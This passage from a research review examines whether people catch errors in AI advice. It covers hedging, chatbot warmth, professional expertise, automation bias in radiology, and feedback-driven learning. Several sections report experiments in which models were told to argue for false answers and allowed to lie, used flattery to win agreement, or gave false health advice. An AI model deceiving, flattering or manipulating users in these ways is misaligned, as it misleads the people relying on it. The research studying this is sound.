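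Matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They had better grounds for doubting the model's answer but did not know which answer to choose instead. Outside an experiment, a user who doubts the model can ask a pharmacist or ring a helpline, so knowing when to doubt it could be more useful than these scores suggest.

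Wording that matches the probability a model gives its answer can't reveal an error when that probability is high. For example, a model that has learned an outdated legal rule from hundreds of old judgments may give the wrong answer a high probability, and the matching wording would then be "I am sure".

### Hedging

Earlier research showed that people react strongly to hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on those that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. With the more neutral "I would answer it's", the figure was 68%.

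Reliance was less predictable for phrases in the middle of the range. People relied on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time but on "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52%, though few writers would intend a difference between them. The phrases were also shown without real AI answers, so people had nothing else to base a decision on and were almost certain to follow the wording.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedging on medical questions in an experiment with 404 people. Hedged answers reduced overreliance and raised the share of questions that people got right, especially when the hedge was in the first person, as in the paper's title. However, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) point out in *The Decision to Verify* that the people in that experiment who had AI answers still did worse than those who had none.

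Denecke and Gabarron found little sign that hedging made chatbot replies about symptoms sound less confident. That doesn't contradict the experiments above, because the replies in their study differed in content as well as in hedging, and a polite "it may be worth seeing a doctor" is a much weaker expression of uncertainty than "I am not sure".

Hedging helps people find errors only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones. An AI advisor that hedged everything would make users more suspicious of all its answers without making them better at telling the wrong ones from the right ones (d′).

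### Warm and talkative chatbots

Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer already on the page, which was right for half of the questions each person saw and wrong for the rest. People could ask the chatbot further questions, search the web or use another AI system before choosing one of four options.

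The researchers randomly gave each person either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words, opened with "Amazing question!" and ended by offering to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a person would choose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. This estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from close to nothing to nearly a fourfold increase.

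Warmth had no clear effect on how many of those questions people got right. Because there were three wrong options, someone who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer might have picked another wrong one. Warmth also had no clear effect on whether people checked the answer elsewhere.

The warm version raised the odds of agreement almost as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, although the increase when it was right narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more inclined to agree with the chatbot in general, with little sign that it specifically made errors harder to notice. The slight preference for the outgoing financial advisor over the more careful one fits this pattern. The comparison may also understate the effect of warmth, because people rated even the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7 on average.

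News reports in September 2026 said that a friendly chatbot called Aida made people more confident in false health advice. The original paper is Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. Liao and Sundar told 477 participants that they were testing a new AI health assistant, and Aida then gave the participants false information. For example, it claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

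Every participant saw the same prepared dialogue in one of two styles. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the more conversational Aida recalled details from earlier in the chat, added greetings and small talk, and displayed its replies letter by letter as though typing. People trusted this version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to its conversational style, which they say weakened a common belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. Век also reports that the style did not make people think Aida was more accurate or objective.

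Because the researchers assigned the style at random, the experiment is good evidence that a conversational manner can raise trust in false advice. The reason for this effect is less certain, because the researchers measured people's beliefs about machines but did not control them. Aida also gave only false information, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate. A conversational Aida might have raised trust in correct advice just as much, in which case its style would have made people less suspicious overall without making them any worse at telling correct advice from false advice.

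Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could verify what Aida told them. A notice or icon alone had little effect, but people who used a verification button found the information less credible. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to click the button, 61 did. Those 61 may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the group that had to click it to continue provides better evidence.

### Human-like design

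A human-like presentation might have a similar effect, but the causal evidence is weaker. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, ran an online experiment in which 1,256 people used a financial advice system whose design varied in how human-like it was. People who saw the system as more human-like trusted it more and, through that trust, saw less risk in following its advice. Among people with a lot of financial knowledge, however, those who saw it as more human-like saw more risk.

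The researchers varied the system's design, but their analysis starts from how human-like it seemed to each person. Someone who already trusts a chatbot may be more likely to see it as human-like, so the link could run in either direction. Lower perceived risk also doesn't show that people missed an error, because feeling safer is appropriate when the advice is good.

Simply telling people that an advisor is human may make little difference. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) found in *Normalizing AI* that people recognised whether a message came from a human or an AI, but this did not systematically change how they evaluated it. Knowing the source didn't put people off ChatGPT's legal advice either. The experiments with clearer effects changed the wording or manner of the answer.

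### Tone or content?

Experiments in which people follow confident but wrong AI answers don't necessarily show that the AI's confidence misled them. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reports five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 people. The participants answered hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With wrong AI advice, they gave a third as many correct answers as people without such advice, and were more than twice as confident. A hesitant wrong answer might have misled them too, since most people don't remember the colour of the shirts.

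*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating style from content. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Both kinds of argument changed people's beliefs substantially, and arguments against the theory were not consistently more persuasive. People rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

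Both sides wrote fluently, so fluency could not have helped people tell which side was right. It probably wasn't the main source of persuasion, though. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and there is no reason to think its prose got worse. Much of the model's influence must have come from the false claims themselves. Later corrections reversed the effect, as one would expect if people had believed those claims because they lacked better information.

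## Does knowing the subject help people catch errors?

Knowing the subject helps people catch errors. Doctors with more training in a task reject wrong advice about it more often than doctors with less, but even specialists accept much of it. General literacy in the field (such as a patient's grasp of basic medicine), knowledge of how AI works, and a habit of careful thinking might also help. The evidence for these is much thinner, and knowledge of AI may not help at all.

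Most of the relevant experiments tested doctors, not lay users. They are still useful here because several gave the same wrong advice to people with different amounts of training.

### Doctors given the same wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 breast X-rays into the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. Each X-ray came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

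| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (RSNA, 2023) reports that even very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, misjudged more than half of the cases in which the AI was wrong. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement.

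The table probably exaggerates the damage from wrong suggestions, because nobody read the X-rays without suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised the first column as much as wrong ones lowered the second. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than in systems that hospitals use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

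*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that wasn't there. Without AI, inexperienced readers correctly rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time, the same as very experienced readers. With the false marks, inexperienced readers fell to 23%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Readers with moderate experience fell from 60% to 47%. On these scans, then, inexperienced readers did as well as very experienced ones without AI but were much more likely to be misled by its false marks. With only 30 readings per group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

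Fairly short specialist training may also help people catch errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared early-stage trainee radiologists with advanced trainees who had completed a placement in breast imaging. When the patient had cancer, misleading AI output nearly halved the early-stage trainees' accuracy. The advanced trainees chose the right next step in 88% of cancer cases with correct output and 96% with misleading output, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of the early-stage trainees' difficulty had nothing to do with AI, since they picked the right category for only 44% of cancers even when the AI output was correct.

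*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that is the closest of these experiments to ordinary chatbot use. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors could see its normal advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

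Doctors with the normal advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty advice scored 73.3%. The faulty advice was wrong in only three of the six cases, so the second score understates the effect of a wrong answer. If those doctors did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they averaged about 62% on the three faulty ones. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the errors may have had a larger effect on the doctors who read them.

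### Telling wrong advice from right

An older experiment on chest X-rays shows how well people separate wrong advice from right, which a fall in accuracy doesn't show. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight cases with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. The doctors then agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, so disagreeing counts as flagging it as wrong.

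Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other doctors were about 38 points less accurate. Specialist training appears not to help by this measure, but approximate hit and false-alarm rates calculated from the published figures lead to a different conclusion.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | Doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses |
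|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 28% |
| Other doctors | 38% | 25% | 0.4 | 42% |

The radiologists caught only somewhat more of the wrong advice than the other doctors did, but they rejected far less of the correct advice. Their d′ was therefore more than three times as high. A medical degree alone gave the other doctors little ability to judge this advice, which suggests that knowledge has to be quite specific to the question to help. Someone who knows a lot about nutrition may be no better than anyone else at judging a chatbot's answer about a drug dose.

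Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice that human experts had written, but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale but followed it just as often. So "automation bias" may be a slightly misleading name here, since doctors deferred to a supposed colleague too.

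Professionals also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithmic advice is strongest among highly trained experts.

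Correct advice also seems to help beginners most, although they are less protected when the advice is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Biased AI answers greatly reduced the beginners' gains.

### Three doctors marking 70 answers

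The number of errors people report doesn't always rise steadily with experience. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) took 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff had sent to an advice centre in Germany in 2023. Three doctors compared the centre's replies with answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and noted any that contained false information.

| Evaluator | Experience | ChatGPT answers flagged | Advice centre's answers flagged |
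|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 year | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 4 years | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 23 years | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The expert flagged the most answers from both sources, while the beginner flagged more of ChatGPT's answers than the advanced doctor did. Nobody independently established which answers were wrong, so these figures don't measure the share of real errors each evaluator caught. The expert may have found more real errors or applied a stricter standard, and the evaluators' comments show that they sometimes counted omissions as errors. There was only one evaluator at each level, so the effect of experience can't be separated from personal habit.

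The three also saw the centre's reply beside ChatGPT's, a comparison that a chatbot user doesn't have. They recognised nearly every ChatGPT answer as AI-written, even though the researchers had tried to hide the source.

Catching an error can require very specific knowledge. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and warned that it might interact with a strong painkiller. It also called Actrapid, a brand of insulin, a painkiller. A pharmacist would notice both mistakes immediately. Both descriptions would seem plausible to someone who has never heard of the drugs, though a quick search for either name would reveal the mistake.

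### Why it helps to have an answer first

Expertise helps partly because experts can work out their own answer and compare it with the AI's. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. This check is more useful when the person's own answer is more likely to be right.

Suppose a specialist is right 90% of the time when the AI is right, and makes the same mistake as the AI 5% of the time when it is wrong. If she flags every disagreement, she catches 95% of the wrong advice and rejects 10% of the correct advice, which gives her a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9. Suppose a lay user is right 55% of the time when the AI is right, and makes the same mistake 25% of the time when it is wrong. If he flags every disagreement, he catches 75% of the wrong advice but also rejects 45% of the correct advice. His d′ is only about 0.8, because a disagreement shows him that at least one of the two answers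 is wrong but gives him little indication of which.

Specialists in the experiments did much worse than this imaginary one. A likely reason is that the advice arrived with the case, so they didn't need to form their own answer first. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague only after reviewing a case themselves. A doctor who gets advice earlier may settle on one diagnosis and look mainly for signs that support it. In their experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful when the abnormality was in a part of the X-ray where readers are known to miss things.

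Something similar happens between people in British breast screening, where two readers examine each X-ray. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that they agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced, and less often when the second was. The second opinion was evidently not fully independent, although the study found no harm to the service's results.

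An AI can also mislead an expert by missing something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers knew what a cancer looks like, but the lack of a prompt apparently made them less likely to find one. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but the effect was large, and this is the closest study here to a test of omissions.

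Time pressure probably makes it harder to work out an independent answer, but these experiments did not test that. The registry entry for the Pakistani trial, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists fatigue and putting efficiency before thoroughness among the possible causes of automation bias. Every doctor in the trial had the same 75 minutes, so its results can't show whether more time would have helped.

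The ability to form an answer can also fade. A Polish study that Sánchez reviews looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them in the three months before their clinics adopted an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study only compared the two periods, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

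Lay users usually see the AI's answer before forming their own, because they ask when they don't have one. They can still write down a guess before asking, and in the German triage experiment, people who did so often kept a correct first choice when the advice was wrong.

### How far ahead of lay users are professionals?

None of these experiments gave the same wrong advice to professionals and lay users, so they can't measure the gap between the two groups. Differences among doctors give a rough idea of what specialist training adds. Radiologists rejected about 12 percentage points more of the wrong advice than other doctors in Gaube's experiment, and very experienced radiologists were right about 26 points more often than inexperienced ones in Dratsch's. The gap between a radiologist and someone who has never studied an X-ray is presumably larger.

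Doctors in the GPT-3 study marked down answers that lay readers mostly accepted, but the comparison isn't fair because the doctors' own judgments defined which answers were wrong. The doctors were also looking for faults, while the lay participants were reading the answers as advice.

Comparing results across studies is even less reliable. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings, for a d′ of about 1.1. That is slightly below the 1.3 that Denecke and Gabarron found among members of the public reading health advice. Some of the health errors were much easier to see, so the difference doesn't show that lay people are better than experts at catching errors.

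The experts in *EduPanel* also rarely changed their own ratings after reading the AI's, because they had already made up their minds. As a result, they were rarely misled when the AI was wrong, but they also rarely benefited when it was right.

### General literacy in the field

Most lay users know something about the subject they ask about, but it is unclear whether this helps them catch errors. In their survey, Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between self-rated health literacy and trust, but they did not test whether health literacy helped people find errors.

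In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One participant looked for answers that sounded like "a weird way to say it", which would miss any error in ordinary wording. As with satisfaction ratings, people judging their own ability to catch errors can't take into account the ones they never noticed.

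*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes examples of users both missing and catching errors. The researchers checked 50 conversations and found 12 replies with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user preferred the reply with the most mistakes. But one user, who would be a lay person for most advice but was an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model on them until it made something up.

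Knowing the subject can also help prevent the AI from making an error in the first place. The law students in the *LexPilot* experiment and the financial planner who asked about her firm were better placed than most people to know which facts to mention. Someone with a little legal or financial literacy may get better advice by asking a better question, and a test that gives everyone the same answer would not measure this benefit.

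### Knowledge of AI

All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and the faulty advice still lowered their scores. This gives some reason to doubt that knowing chatbots invent things protects people who don't know the subject. The course may have helped somewhat, but as Sánchez notes, the trial had no group of untrained doctors to compare them with.

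In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, no measured personal characteristic, including self-reported knowledge of AI, significantly predicted which doctors would follow wrong advice.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about the general public. Participants answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in American law school admissions, which require no knowledge of law. In the first study, everyone had to consult ChatGPT at least once per question. In the second, some people had ChatGPT and others worked alone, and the researchers promised extra money to those who accurately estimated their own scores.

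| | People | Actual score (of 20) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The second study in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* doesn't support the paper's claim that AI causes the overconfidence, because people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. ChatGPT raised people's scores, but ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it. On average, users did not improve its answers by filtering out the wrong ones.

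Participants also rated how sure they were of each answer. In the first study, their ratings averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Their AUC was 0.62 (a d′ of about 0.4), only a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

In both studies, people who said they understood AI technology better overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2, so self-rated understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Aalto University's claim that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence" makes the link sound much stronger than it is. People who reported more technical understanding were also no better at knowing which of their answers were wrong. The first study found no clear link, and in the second they did slightly worse. Because participants rated their own AI literacy, those who overrated their scores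 may have overrated their understanding too.

This makes some sense, since general doubt about chatbots doesn't reveal which step in a particular logic problem is false.

### A habit of careful thinking

Fourth, some people may catch more errors because they habitually stop and think. Psychologists measure part of this tendency as need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort. The experiments above did not test this explanation, and the available evidence is indirect.

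When Fernandes and colleagues asked participants in the first study how they had used ChatGPT, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the result. Another 22% said they worked out their own answer and used ChatGPT to check it, which in theory should help most with catching errors.

The published scores for these groups seem to contain a mistake. As printed, people who worked out their own answers scored only 10.5, compared with about 13 for everyone else. But those group averages give an overall average of 12.5, and the paper reports 13.0. If the 10.5 belongs to the 17 people whose answers the researchers could not classify, the overall average is 12.9, and people who formed their own answers scored 13.3, much like everyone else. That reading also fits the researchers' conclusion that strategy made no visible difference. People also chose their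 own strategy, so those who found the questions hard may have relied on ChatGPT more.

Paying people to judge themselves accurately apparently did little. ChatGPT users who were offered a bonus in the second study were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than users in the first study, who were offered none. Trying harder may not help much when a person lacks the relevant knowledge. According to medical research that Sánchez reviews, gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and training doctors only to avoid such biases has had inconsistent results.

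## Do people learn from experience when to distrust an AI advisor?

People can learn to distrust a bad AI advisor if someone tells them after each answer whether it was right. Without this feedback, they follow two advisors about equally often even when one has always been right and the other always wrong. Even with feedback, people often judge the advisor as a whole and apply that judgement to questions where it doesn't hold.

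### Five conversations with an advisor

The most direct evidence comes from four experiments that Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 questions on their own, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it into the pool. (It falls, because a floating rock displaces its weight in water and a sunken one only its volume.)

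Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for in each conversation and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, the assigned answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

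The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after every conversation, but the 128 in the second never did. In both experiments, students had little confidence in their own answer to the fifth question.

| Advisor's record so far | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

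Feedback helped less than one might expect. Students who had just seen the advisor fail four times in a row rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still switched to its answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched anyway because they were so unsure. Switching was not always a mistake, since the advisor's fifth answer was right for about half of the students.

The third experiment, a harder test, randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched was overrelying on it. Instead of having a conversation, some students saw only a one-line "hint" stating the AI's answer.

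| Advisor's record so far | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, without feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed the previously helpful advisor far more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, they followed the unhelpful one slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

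After feedback had taught these students that the advisor was reliable, 67% of them gave up a correct answer they were almost certain of when the advisor gave a wrong one. Only 38% did so when the advisor had the same good record but the students got no feedback. Learning that an advisor is usually right seems to have made people more likely to follow its first mistake.

Conversations changed far more minds than hints did, but the advisor's track record affected how much influence both had. People may simply learn how often a source is right, and the AI's arguments may add to its influence regardless of its record.

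### Resisting an error without blaming the advisor

Students without feedback resisted some false answers. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students who disagreed with the advisor switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But those who had resisted several false answers were no warier in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

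Across the four experiments, in conversations where the AI's track record could not explain the result, people were only somewhat more likely to switch to its answer when it was right (81%) than when it was wrong (71%). If refusing to switch counts as flagging the advice, people flagged 29% of wrong answers and 19% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3.

That advantage depended on how confident people were. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 percentage point for someone 50% sure of their own answer and 17 points for someone 90% sure. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, when the advantage is small. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

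Discussion exposed some falsehoods. One question was when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size daily and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations.

### Human advisors and flattery

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants recruited online. All 263 people receiving advice got feedback, and their advisors were right in either all or half of the first four conversations. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's answer 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the person and the advisor agreed from the start.

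In first conversations where the advisor disagreed with them, 83% of people switched to the AI's answer, compared with 50% who switched to a human advisor's. Because trust in the AI started high, experience could lower it more than raise it. By the fifth conversation, 90% switched if the AI had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%.

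The human advisors had no special knowledge and often had to defend an answer they didn't believe, so this doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor. In the fifth conversation, they persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing against it. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. The drop was larger for the human advisors, but that difference could be due to chance.

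The odds that a participant ended up agreeing with the AI were about two and a half times as high when its opening message flattered them. But flattery was not randomly assigned, so the AI may have flattered people who were already easier to persuade.

People with a high need for cognition were somewhat harder to persuade, while self-rated expertise made no clear difference. This is more direct evidence for the value of careful thinking than the ChatGPT logic test, but these people may have resisted good advice as well as bad.

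All of these rates probably overstate how easily an ordinary chatbot misleads people. The researchers chose questions that people find hard. In a trial run, students got 47% right, slightly worse than chance. The AI was also instructed to argue its side, as in the experiment with two funds, and participants had no financial stake in their answers.

### Why real advice rarely comes with feedback

Outside a laboratory, nobody tells users the correct answer after each conversation. Much advice is a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after someone has used it. Its results may come late or be noisy, as with investments. A job application can fail for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot's advice on the covering letter. Sometimes users get no feedback at all. For example, a tenant who accepts a settlement on a chatbot's advice will not find out what a court would have awarded.

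A small calculation shows how little noisy feedback can teach. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot's advice on minor illnesses is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of people recover within a week after right advice, and 80% after wrong advice. If the user recovers, the chance that the advice was right becomes

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.72 / 0.88, or about 82%.

The user has waited a week to move from 80% to 82%.

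People often don't change their rating of an AI's reliability, even after prompt, clear feedback on whether it was right. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating did not change.

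This sounds like stubbornness, but often a rating should hardly change. The researchers compared people's ratings with a standard formula for learning from evidence. If someone starts with a belief p and gives it the weight of S past observations, then after c right answers and f wrong ones the belief should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f).

If p is 80% and S is 10, one right answer raises the belief to 82% and one wrong answer lowers it to 73%. Someone who leaves the slider at 80% after a right answer is therefore only about two points too low. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their rating when the result was further from what they expected. They caution that an unchanged rating may only reflect rounding or fatigue.

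### Giving up on an advisor that is usually right

Seeing an advisor make mistakes can also lead people to rely on it too little (underreliance). *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied forecasts by statistical algorithms, which are generally more accurate than human forecasts. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the future predictions of an algorithm or of a person. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. The paper attributes this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

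The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues partly supports this. The AI lost much of its influence when its record was mixed, while the human advisors lost hardly any. But the AI had been so much more persuasive at the start that, even with a mixed record, it was still at least as persuasive as they were. Unlike a forecasting formula, a chatbot can argue for its next answer.

People also don't always abandon a tool that makes mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents with one error, 24 cents with three and 21 cents with five.

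If anything, participants seem to have reacted too weakly to the errors. An increase from one error in ten to five in ten lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points, which cuts the expected value of a 50-cent reward by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Some caution in adjusting bids was reasonable, because ten diagrams are not much evidence and success also depended on the participants' own instructions to the tool.

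### Judging one ability by another

Experience with an AI advisor is most useful if it shows people which kinds of question the advisor gets wrong. People usually assume that questions that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption with school maths problems and ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date. The model's success had no relation to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do better on problems that are easy for humans, and a failure on one of these lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one.

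Practice did not fully teach people when to use the AI. In another experiment by the same researchers, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of people ended up choosing it for every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box".

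The kind of error also affects how much trust people lose. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some useless answers are more human misunderstandings than others. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, explaining where in the car to fit it would be unhelpful, but recommending baby food would be stranger. Of the parents who saw more human errors, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw stranger ones. The chatbot was mostly accurate, so the stranger errors put some people off a useful tool.

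Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce bids more than errors on hard ones, but found no clear difference (23 cents versus 25). The effect may depend on the task, or on how easily people see a pattern in the errors.

A correct answer can also lead people to expect too much of a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of whether people's expectations about one question changed after they saw a model's answer to another. In one case, a model correctly tracked which positions footballers had swapped, and people then expected it to solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it failed. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models tested, matched people's expectations best when a wrong answer did no more harm than a missed opportunity, and worst, though by a small margin, when wrong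 answers were very harmful. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

Lay users can test a chatbot only on what they already know. An electrician who finds it reliable on wiring has learned very little about whether it is reliable on divorce law.

### Teaching people where a model fails

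People who don't learn a model's weaknesses from experience could be taught them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would use an AI for each of 20 test questions, before and after teaching them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting where the model would fail.

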